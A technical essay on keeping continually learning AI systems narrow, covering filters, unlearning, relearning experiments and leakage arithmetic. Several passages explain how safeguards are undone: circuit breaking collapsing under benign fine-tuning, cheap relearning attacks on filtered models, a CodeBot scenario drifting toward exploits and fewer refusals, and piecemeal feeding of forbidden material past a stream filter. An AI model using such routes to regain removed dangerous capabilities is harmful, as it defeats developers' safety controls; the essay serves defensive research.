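# Keeping a Continually Learning AI System's Knowledge Narrow: Filters, Frozen Parts, Unlearning and Rollback

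## Narrow knowledge and how learning in use widens it

An AI system has narrow knowledge if it performs well inside a stated domain and poorly outside it, even after a modest effort to draw out hidden ability. A narrow coding assistant would write good software but be useless for virology questions. Developers can aim for knowledge narrowness when they first build a system, but it is harder to keep when the system goes on learning after release, because users bring in material from whatever they are working on. Developers have four technical controls for keeping knowledge narrow. They can filter the data from use before training on it, restrict which parts of the model may change, periodically train the model to remove unwanted knowledge (unlearning), or go back to a saved copy that passed its tests.

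*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes efficiency and safety as possible benefits of narrow systems. A coding assistant carries a great deal of knowledge that its work never requires, and a smaller network might do the same job. A narrow system may also have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and researchers may find it easier to understand how it works and verify its properties. More speculatively, the paper suggests that a world of narrow tools could lower the risk of people losing control of AI, since acting autonomously takes a wide range of skills.

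### How a model learns before and after release

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The model receives text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers begin with pretraining, which uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more on nearly every subject. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective body of data. Fine-tuning can change every parameter, or it can freeze them all and train only a small addition called an adapter. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

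Most models stay frozen after release, so nothing a user types changes their parameters. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. The user's text goes into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at one time. As the law professor Wilf-Townsend explains in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), the model keeps none of this text after the session ends. New versions appear as separate releases, and evaluators can test each one before release.

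A continually learning system trains on data from its own use, called the update stream. In each update cycle, the developer collects data from this stream, trains the system on it, tests the result and releases it. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Some specialised products began learning from use sooner. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which sells a code editor, ships a retrained coding model as often as every five hours.

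### Three conditions that look alike

A specialised system may do badly on off-domain questions, meaning questions on subjects it is not supposed to learn, for different reasons. Training may never have put the knowledge into its parameters. Or the parameters may still hold the knowledge, and later training has only stopped it from showing in the output, as when a system refuses to answer. A third kind of system has nothing on the subject in its parameters but answers well once a search tool or an uploaded document supplies the facts. All three can be described as models that "don't know" something, but they behave very differently once training resumes.

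O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, produced all three conditions in one family of models. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For others, they first filtered out documents on dual-use biology, a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. They also fine-tuned the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. On plain questions, the two approaches gave similar results, with poor scores on the biology and general ability nearly intact.

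The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a harmless collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the models regained the biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. For a continually learning system, this result is more worrying than any deliberate attack, because a stream of updates amounts to harmless fine-tuning that never stops. If a system is kept narrow by suppressing knowledge, updates from entirely permitted data may restore that knowledge. Wikipedia articles cover many subjects, so updates on code alone might restore less, but a developer would have to check.

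To test the look-up condition, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, once closed-book and once open-book, with the abstract in the context window. The filtered models did well on the open-book test. Circuit-broken models resisted answering even with the abstract, so the two methods protect against different things. No model resisted when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test.

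Looking a fact up is usually the mildest of the three conditions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document that retrieval turns up, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the parameters. But learning in use weakens this distinction. A document the system reads becomes part of the session's record, and if that record enters the update stream, the next cycle can train the document's contents into the parameters.

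### Measuring what a model holds

The cheapest measure is loss on off-domain text. For a text of T tokens it is the average surprise per token:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that has learned a lot of medicine predicts medical text well and has a low loss on it. The measure needs no exam questions and can cover a whole subject. Researchers can also convert it into computation, which makes the size of an effect easier to grasp. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from pretraining data and report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine for their largest models. Competence in the filtered subject had become about 7,000 times dearer to reach.

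A high loss is good evidence that a model lacks knowledge that was kept out from the start, as in Rathi and Radford's work, but poor evidence that it has lost knowledge after fine-tuning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the second point in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar gives several interchangeable rules for expanding each symbol. The researchers pretrained small models on the full grammar, deleted half of the rules, and fine-tuned the models on text from the remaining rules. The share of deleted rules in the models' output fell from one half to almost nothing, and the loss on sequences made entirely from deleted rules rose, which would usually be taken to mean that the models had forgotten those rules. The researchers then built sequences in which the deleted rules appeared only in the context, while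 the token to predict followed a permitted rule. On these sequences the loss stayed close to the best achievable value for far longer, which showed that the models could still interpret rules they no longer used in their output.

An elicitation test is therefore needed, which first trains or prompts the model to bring out hidden ability and then measures it. A light version puts a few worked examples in the prompt; O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-and-answer pairs. A heavier version disturbs the model's internal activations to search for a pattern that unlocks correct answers. The heaviest version they tried fine-tuned the model on the forbidden subject itself, using 305 million tokens of biology text, and took about 17 hours on two processors.

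The test questions need as much care as the prompting. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on their four-option biology benchmark, where blind guessing scores 25%. So they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models performed at chance on that version.

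Any capable model will learn a subject if trained on it for long enough, so the useful result of a fine-tuning test is how fast the model learns. Suppressed knowledge comes back in a few steps, while knowledge the model never had takes longer to learn. *DETER* (2026), a study of models made to resist tampering, therefore tracks the loss on held-out medical text and the loss on correct answers to medical exam questions throughout fine-tuning on medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers could undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, while their own filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. The "modest effort" in the definition of narrowness therefore needs a number. A claim that a system is narrow means little unless the developer states the domain, the effort the testers spent, and the score that counts as poor.

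### Widening without an attacker

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem of learning in use with an imagined coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developer trains it on code, and before it goes on sale, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. After release, its parameters change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities as part of their job, and over six months CodeBot learns exploitation techniques from them through these updates. Nobody attacked the system or intended this result, but the evaluators' report no longer describes it accurately.

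The same piece describes a related scenario in which users who push back against a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so a system that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. The system becomes more willing to help, which could happen without it learning any new facts. In practice, wider knowledge and weaker refusals would make each other worse, because an assistant that has learned more about exploits can reveal more when it refuses less.

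CodeBot is a thought experiment, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. How fast a real assistant's knowledge would widen depends on how much of this talk its users produce and how much of it reaches training. Wilf-Townsend raises the same possibility for a model in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory, where everyday work could slowly and inadvertently add to the model's abilities in biology.

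With a frozen model, the developer's safety work comes last, and no later training can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that learning in use takes it away. Keeping a subject out of pretraining does much less good if the system can later learn it from its users. The essay treats updates as less worrying if they are bounded so that the system cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. Much of the case for lasting narrowness depends on whether anyone can set such a bound for knowledge.

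### The argument that narrowness can last

The case that a system can stay narrow through any number of update cycles has five premises:

1. The system is narrow at the start.
2. The filter admits only in-domain data to training.
3. In-domain data teaches only in-domain knowledge.
4. Limits on parameter changes keep whatever slips through from becoming broad ability.
5. Unlearning or rollback removes the remainder before it accumulates.

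The argument is structured like a proof by induction. Premise 1 is the base case, and the other four are supposed to guarantee that a system that is narrow before an update cycle is still narrow after it. If premises 2 and 3 held perfectly, premises 4 and 5 would be unnecessary. But no one expects a filter to be perfect, so the argument needs them to compensate for its errors.

A crude calculation shows how the errors add up. Let k be the amount of off-domain knowledge in the system. Suppose each cycle adds an amount a, through the filter's mistakes or through permitted data that teaches more than it should, and the clean-up then removes a fraction r of everything present. After each cycle the new amount is (1 − r)(k + a). Over many cycles, k settles at a(1 − r)/r, which is a if the clean-up removes half and 9a if it removes a tenth. With no clean-up, k grows without limit. Knowledge is not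 really a single quantity, and the amount added will vary from cycle to cycle, but the calculation shows how much depends on the clean-up actually removing knowledge. If it only suppresses the knowledge, k keeps rising by a every cycle while the test results stay flat.

Later sections test premises 2 to 5. The first can be tested here, because it concerns the system before any learning in use begins.

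### Does the system start out narrow?

Michaud and colleagues observe that today's domain-specific models are typically general models fine-tuned for a task, with some notable exceptions. The main reason is cost. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) says that fine-tuning an existing model is common practice because pretraining has become prohibitively expensive.

Cursor built Composer 2, the coding model it launched in March 2026, from Kimi K2.5, a general model with 1.04 trillion parameters, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company continued the pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code. It then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards whole attempts at a task, and let this change all the parameters. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described the model as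 trained solely on coding datasets, which readers could easily take to mean that it knows only code. That description can fit only the training that Cursor added, and only loosely. Cursor's stated aim was strong coding at a lower price. Its benchmark results, such as 73.7 on the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, measure coding ability, so they are not evidence that the model lacks knowledge of other subjects.

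Jain and colleagues (2023), in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues use as an epigraph, describe fine-tuning as putting a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain largely intact, so that a little relevant training revives them. Luo and colleagues found that this recovery becomes harder as fine-tuning continues. Besides their work with the artificial grammar, they pretrained a small model on passages of English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model all but stopped producing French well before the hundredth training step, but its internal ability to tell coherent French from the same words in shuffled order began to fail only later. When the researchers put French back into the training before this internal ability began to fail, the model recovered it immediately, but after that, relearning was markedly harder. The results were similar for English and Turkish, which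 share much less structure.

So suppression can turn into real loss with enough further training, and a specialised system trained only on in-domain data could become narrow simply by staying in service. Under the mechanism that Luo and colleagues propose, this would happen slowly. They attribute the suppression to a steady push from the new data, and the later erosion to random noise that builds up over many parameter updates. In the grammar experiments, the time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each training step), while the time to erosion was inversely proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make suppression take ten times as many steps and erosion a hundred times as many. A developer who updates a live product in small steps therefore lengthens the period in which the old knowledge is hidden but recoverable.

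Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. Premise 4 recommends limiting parameter changes to keep out new off-domain knowledge, but these limits also preserve the old off-domain knowledge. When Luo and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the parameters back towards their pretrained values, the erosion came later or not at all. An adapter on a frozen general model is the extreme case, because every original parameter stays in place and anyone who can switch the adapter off can recover the general model.

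These experiments used small models and one kind of training. The researchers saw the same separation only in limited cases in two open coding models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they did not study reinforcement learning, which Cursor relies on. A hundred steps in a small bilingual model can't be used to estimate how long the same change would take in a trillion-parameter system. The direction of the result still agrees with what O'Brien and colleagues saw at 6.9 billion parameters, where some harmless encyclopaedia text was enough to bring the biology knowledge back.

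Premise 1 is best supported for a model whose developer filtered the pretraining data and trained from scratch. Even then, the evidence covers only medicine and one area of biology, not everything outside a stated domain. For a specialised model built on a general one, it is safer to assume premise 1 is false until testers have fine-tuned the model on ordinary in-domain data, measured it again outside the domain, and found that no removed knowledge has returned.

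## Filtering deployment data before training

Premise 2 of the argument requires a filter that admits only in-domain data to training. In each update cycle, a program scores every transcript, file and correction collected from users and drops the items that score badly, and the developer trains on the rest. Nearly all research on such filters concerns pretraining data, which a developer collects and filters once. The results are good enough to take the method seriously, and they provide most of the numbers needed to estimate what happens when a filter has to work every day.

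### How a filter sorts data

A filter can use a block-list, which drops only the listed subjects, or an allow-list, which keeps only the listed subjects. Keeping a system narrow needs an allow-list, since nobody can list every subject that a coding assistant should not learn. However, the best-documented filters are block-lists, because researchers built them to remove one hazardous subject from a general collection of text.

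Some of the clearest allow-lists are those for "vintage" language models, whose developers admit only text written before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. A date is a simple rule, yet the model still learned that Franklin D. Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937, as Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists some ways later material gets into old text. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes, and later editors add credits. Its developers wrote rules to remove these but still describe complete removal as challenging. A coding assistant's allow-list would face the same difficulty, because a permitted software project can contain pages of documentation about medicine.

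Running a large language model over every document takes too much computation, so developers often start with a crude test and save the better one for doubtful cases. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted biology, which left 6,178 terms after a second check. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. A small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, could then review the rest. Building and running both passes took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The researchers also tried the keyword list alone, dropping every document it flagged.

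The second pass restores permitted documents that the first pass flagged by mistake. It can't catch anything the first pass missed, so the filter's overall recall is the product of the two passes' recalls. If a keyword list catches 98% of off-domain items and the classifier recognises 95% of those, the filter catches about 93% overall.

Adding a more capable second model to a filter may not improve it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from simple string matching to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model. The large model scored best on their test documents, narrowly ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. But when they added it as a second step after the small classifier, the combination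 did worse than the classifier alone. They suspect this was because of the test documents, which language models had written and which may not have resembled real pretraining text.

Filters can also work on single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested two ways of doing this. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. The reason to filter tokens is that a model can learn a lot from short passages. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. A document filter would have had to discard a lot of good English to remove that French.

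Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that researchers can describe in words. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, with 224 million parameters, and reads the text in both directions.

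The developer must also set a threshold, the score above which the filter drops an item. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two passes removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training. At a threshold of 0.5, they removed 2%.

### What filtering achieves in one training run

In a single training run, filtering can keep most of a subject out of a model with little effect on its other abilities. On the version of the biology test that scores each answer separately, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 36% and the model filtered by keywords alone scored 24%, where guessing gives 25%. On the multiple-choice version the score fell less, from 43% to 35%, so either some knowledge remained or the model had learned tricks for choosing among options. Keyword filtering lowered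 the average on four general benchmarks from 56.1% to 55.5%. When both filtering passes were used throughout training, the general average was 57.4% and the biology scores were about as low.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. At the largest size, removing tokens produced the 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine, while filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but had no measurable effect on more distant subjects. In tests of different thresholds on 521-million-parameter models, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

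A filtered model may still answer questions about the subject removed from its training data. Some of Rathi and Radford's models gave fluent but false answers to medical questions, so a narrow system also needs to learn to decline. They found that refusal was easier to teach after token removal. When trained to refuse only medical questions, the token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

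Filtering also works on data other than text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. They removed viral proteins from the training data with filters ranging from narrow to wide. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.10 nats with the narrowest filter and 0.16 with the widest. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much.

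Maiwald and colleagues also found that a filter for some viral families had little effect on the others. This helps a developer who wants to preserve neighbouring knowledge, but it also means that a block-list protects only against the subjects on it. The evidence is limited to one model design and one training run per configuration. The damage to predictions of mutation effects was statistically clear only in the two largest models.

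Results from a commercial developer were more modest. At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues cut a medium-sized model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, so the 2.9-point drop is a third of the 8.7 points the model had scored above chance.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' published descriptions of their models often omit how much data they filtered, so it is hard to tell how typical any of these figures are. The paper also says it is an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely entangled with useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. That may be the most important case for a coding assistant. A filter can pick out medicine and virology fairly easily because their vocabularies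 rarely turn up in ordinary code. Exploits are harder to filter because they are themselves code, and the people fixing a flaw may need to understand them.

### How quickly a filtered model relearns

These scores are from models at the end of training, but a continually learning system keeps training. The closest evidence for such a system comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately taught a filtered model the subject it lacked.

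O'Brien and colleagues concede that even their longest attack, of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, was not much training in absolute terms. They place more hope in the difficulty attackers would have finding good training data. The biology datasets and tests they borrowed come from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already has suitable data could undo the filter's effect for less than $100 in computing.

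Filtering was no more durable in Maiwald and colleagues' own models. Fine-tuning on the removed viral families restored almost all of the lost performance, and even for the most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, it cost only $47 to $79 in processor time. The data is easy to obtain because most viral sequences are public. On one task, fine-tuning on permitted data alone restored part of the lost performance, which is a problem for premise 3.

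Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to unwanted text. Bringing their largest models back to the unfiltered level in medicine took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold. The two teams used different unlearning methods, subjects and measures of recovery, so it isn't safe to assume that filtering generally resists relearning ten times better than unlearning.

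The studies also seem to disagree on how model size affects relearning. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less relearning data as a share of their pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew. Some of the disagreement may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. In absolute terms, larger protein models needed more relearning data.

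An attacker who wants to add excluded knowledge to a model usually has to pay for training and obtain the text. In a continually learning system, the developer already pays for the training and users supply the text for free. Keeping the knowledge out therefore depends on the filter's recall (the share of text on the subject that it catches) and on how many tokens of that text the model needs to learn the subject.

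### How fast a leak adds up

Suppose that a popular assistant collects 25 billion tokens a day, that 1% of them are off-domain, and that the filter has a recall of 98%. The stream then contains 250 million off-domain tokens a day, and the filter misses 2% of them, or 5 million. At that rate the system will have trained on 305 million off-domain tokens, the amount in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, after 61 days. In general,

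days = D / (N · b · (1 − R))

where D is the amount of text that would teach the subject, N the number of tokens collected each day, b the off-domain share and R the recall. The result is very sensitive to recall:

| Recall | Off-domain tokens trained on per day | Days to reach 305 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 million | 12 |
| 98% | 5 million | 61 |
| 99% | 2.5 million | 122 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 1,220 |

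The two-pass filter with an overall recall of 93% would get there in about 18 days.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, some of which overstate the leak. It treats all the off-domain text as belonging to one subject, whereas in a real stream the leaked tokens would be spread over law, cookery, medicine and everything else that users bring up. If one leaked token in a hundred concerned the dangerous subject, 61 days would become almost 17 years. The calculation also assumes that the system forgets nothing between updates, that the off-domain share stays at 1%, and that a recall measured on documents applies to tokens. The figure of 305 million is also rough. It is the length of an attack that went through the same papers twice, and nobody has shown that knowledge suddenly returns at that point.

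The most doubtful assumption is that a model learns as much from leaked text as from curated text. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining results give some evidence against it. If 1% of their 500 billion pretraining tokens were off-domain and the filter caught 98% of those, about 100 million off-domain tokens still reached the model. Yet the model performed at chance on the version of the test that scores each answer separately. In the worked example, that much text would leak in 20 days, so the first few weeks of leakage might have very little effect on a model of this size.

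In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts a model memorised. A model of 410 million parameters memorised almost none when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, a smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the loss most, so the model doesn't store facts that make up too little of the data. In the worked example, the leak is only 0.02% of the stream. If the same mechanism applies there, the leak's share of the data matters more than its running total, and it could continue for years without teaching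 the model much.

That conclusion is not safe for a large system, because the critical share falls as models grow, and the largest model Gu and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters. They also used random facts, which a model could only memorise one at a time, whereas the structure of a real subject helps a learner fill in gaps. How often each fact recurs also matters. When the researchers kept the share the same but concentrated it on fewer biographies, their models memorised many more. Deployment data could easily become concentrated in the same way, for example if thousands of programmers discuss the same newly published vulnerability in the same week. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past a filter.

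So the 61-day estimate is probably too pessimistic for a broad subject and a model the size O'Brien and colleagues used. Nobody has run the experiment with a model a hundred times larger and a leak concentrated on one topic.

### How much permitted data the filter discards

Developers can raise recall by lowering the threshold, but they pay for it in permitted data. How much they pay depends on how rare off-domain items are. With F for the share of permitted items that the filter wrongly removes,

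precision = R·b / (R·b + F·(1 − b))

When b is small, even a low error rate on the permitted items produces more mistakes than there are off-domain items to find.

O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% for their keyword list, but neither figure is a good estimate of how the list would perform on a stream of deployment data. Off-domain documents made up 36% of their test collection, far more than any normal stream would contain. The collection also included only web pages that the list had already flagged. Every harmless web page therefore counted as a false positive, which lowered the measured precision. Web pages that the list had missed were excluded, which raised the measured recall. The recall figure mostly reflects performance on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

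The pretraining run is a better guide to precision because the list was applied to ordinary web text, where it removed 8.42% of the documents. If 1% of the documents were off-domain and the list caught 98% of those, its precision was about 12% (0.98/8.42). The classifier results support a similar estimate. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two passes together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about 11% of what the list removed alone.

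These figures imply that the list wrongly removed about 7.5% of permitted documents. If the same error rate held in a stream where only 0.1% of the data was off-domain, precision would fall to about 1.3%. In the worked example, where 1% of the data is off-domain, the filter would discard 2.1 billion tokens a day, nearly 1.9 billion of them permitted.

This waste makes a second pass attractive, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that it can recover much of the permitted data without letting much biology back in. But the data that a filter wrongly removes comes disproportionately from work near the boundary, such as code for hospitals and laboratories. A system that never trains on this work will improve more slowly for the people who do it.

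Token filtering should reduce the waste, because it can drop a paragraph of medical notes and keep the program around it. Its advantage in Rathi and Radford's experiments is a good reason to try it on deployment data. But none of these filtering studies used reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how well token filtering would work for a product like Cursor's, which learns from rewards on whole attempts at a task.

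### Why a stream is harder to filter than a dataset

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that companies offering fine-tuning can filter a customer's entire dataset before training begins. But someone who wants to teach a continually learning agent a forbidden subject can present the material one item at a time, and each item may look harmless. Ordinary users can produce the same pattern by accident when they work on a long project in small steps. A developer who gathers data for several hours before each update could partly solve this by also checking each batch as a whole, for example for a sudden increase in items that score just below the filter's threshold.

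A keyword list with 98% recall on scientific papers could have much lower recall on chat messages, because the filter has to find two suspicious terms and a message may contain only ten words, while a paper contains thousands. Joining messages from the same session before filtering would help, although a long session is more likely to mix permitted and off-domain work.

O'Brien and colleagues' labelled examples were almost entirely scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to teach the classifier to recognise the subject in other forms. A deployment stream also contains error logs, half-written code and languages that the labelled examples may not cover. Its content changes over time, as users adopt new terms after the developer has finished the keyword list. The permitted domain can change too. If the company behind a coding assistant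 starts selling it to hospitals, it has to decide whether medical vocabulary is still off-domain, and either way it will need to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

A developer could detect falling recall only by looking for off-domain items among those the filter let through. In the worked example, 5 million of the roughly 23 billion tokens that pass each day are off-domain, or about one in 4,600. If items are of similar length, reviewers would have to read around 460,000 of them to find a hundred misses. A language model could do much of this reading, but if it resembles the filter, it may overlook the same items. Recall is therefore both the most important number in the leakage calculation and one of the hardest to check, and a developer would have to keep checking it as the stream changes.

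When a filter screens pretraining data, the amount of off-domain text it misses is fixed once training ends, and testers can then measure the effect on the finished model. A continually learning system keeps training on new data, so at any recall below 100%, the amount of missed text keeps growing for as long as people use the system for off-domain work. A better filter only slows this growth, though a recall of 99.9% may slow it enough that the product is retired before the total matters.

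*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that if a system stores what it learns as text, the developer can filter what it has retained as well as what it was shown. The second filter can catch items that the first one missed. Systems that learn by changing their parameters leave no such text to inspect.

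## What permitted data can still teach

Even a filter that let only data from the permitted domain into the update stream would keep the system narrow only if premise 3 also held. The relearning results of O'Brien and colleagues and of Maiwald and colleagues count against that premise, since harmless training data restored some lost ability in both. Permitted data can also let a model infer facts that no document states, improve skills that it then applies to other subjects, or pass on traits of another model that wrote the data.

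### Inferring what no document states

Deleting every document that states a fact can leave indirect evidence for it in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could put such evidence together during training. They chose five cities, including Paris and Lagos, and gave each a meaningless label such as City 50337. Each training document gave the distance or direction from a labelled city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single document identified the labelled city. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents per city, then asked it kinds of questions that the training data did not contain. The model named the right city 56% of the time. When it had to pick a local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

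The researchers ran four other tasks with the same structure:

| Task | Training documents | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from an unnamed city | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | Usually leaned towards the right bias, with low absolute accuracy |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | Wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
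| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions, with no names attached | Picked out the pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Gave the right hidden values a probability of 80% on average |

The coin task is the hardest for a filter to handle. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, so the model must have combined evidence from many documents. A filter that scores one document at a time can't detect this. Similarly, a coding assistant might train on hundreds of crash reports from one company's product that are each ordinary debugging but together show where the product is easiest to attack.

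Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety. Results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the questions, and the researchers had built datasets in which thousands of documents pointed to the same hidden fact, while real data is much messier. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and both models are now old.

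What the model already knew also matters. Training on distances taught it which familiar city a label stood for, but its knowledge of the city's food came from pretraining. A model that had never read about Paris could at best have worked out the city's position on the globe. Inference is therefore more dangerous in a specialised system built on a general model than in one whose developer filtered the pretraining data. Filtering is still an incomplete defence, because a model can also infer new facts from permitted concepts. GPT-3.5 used its general grasp of arithmetic to work out functions such as x + 883, and a model that lacks one branch of biology can still reason from the rest.

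*Connecting the Dots* concerned facts about the world, but later work found that models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned to always take the risky option then described themselves as risky.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) studied inference from an observation to its most likely explanation. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no examples of the chatbots talking. After seeing one or more German replies in its context window, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen none. It failed to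 identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

Their second experiment is closer to a system that keeps learning, because they fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven successive rounds on answers with more and more vowel-initial words. A model that had first been trained on the description of Axolotl reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a model without that training took all seven. So a fact learned in one update cycle may change how quickly a later cycle takes effect, even when that fact is absent from the later data. This is one behaviour in one model, though, and the other experiments on inference used a single round of training on a hidden fact. It is still unclear how well a model would infer something from evidence that arrives over months, mixed with everything else users write.

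### Skills that cross domains

Practice in one subject can also improve general skills, such as breaking a problem into steps or checking an intermediate result. No filter could prevent this, because these skills come from the in-domain data the developer wants to use.

Training on one subject can greatly improve a model's performance on another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on one subject at a time. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject it trained on, though mathematics data helped most and puzzles least. Training on other subjects also improved its performance on a difficult science test, but less readily. Logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly when the training data included them.

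*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Training on other subjects improved performance a lot in mathematics, code and science, but only a little in logic, simulation and work with tables. The last three are less common in pretraining data, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the model making better use of what it already knows. A result from *REASONING GYM* (2025) fits this explanation. Training on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8% and on a group of "cognition" tasks by 13.1%, although the model did poorly at the games themselves.

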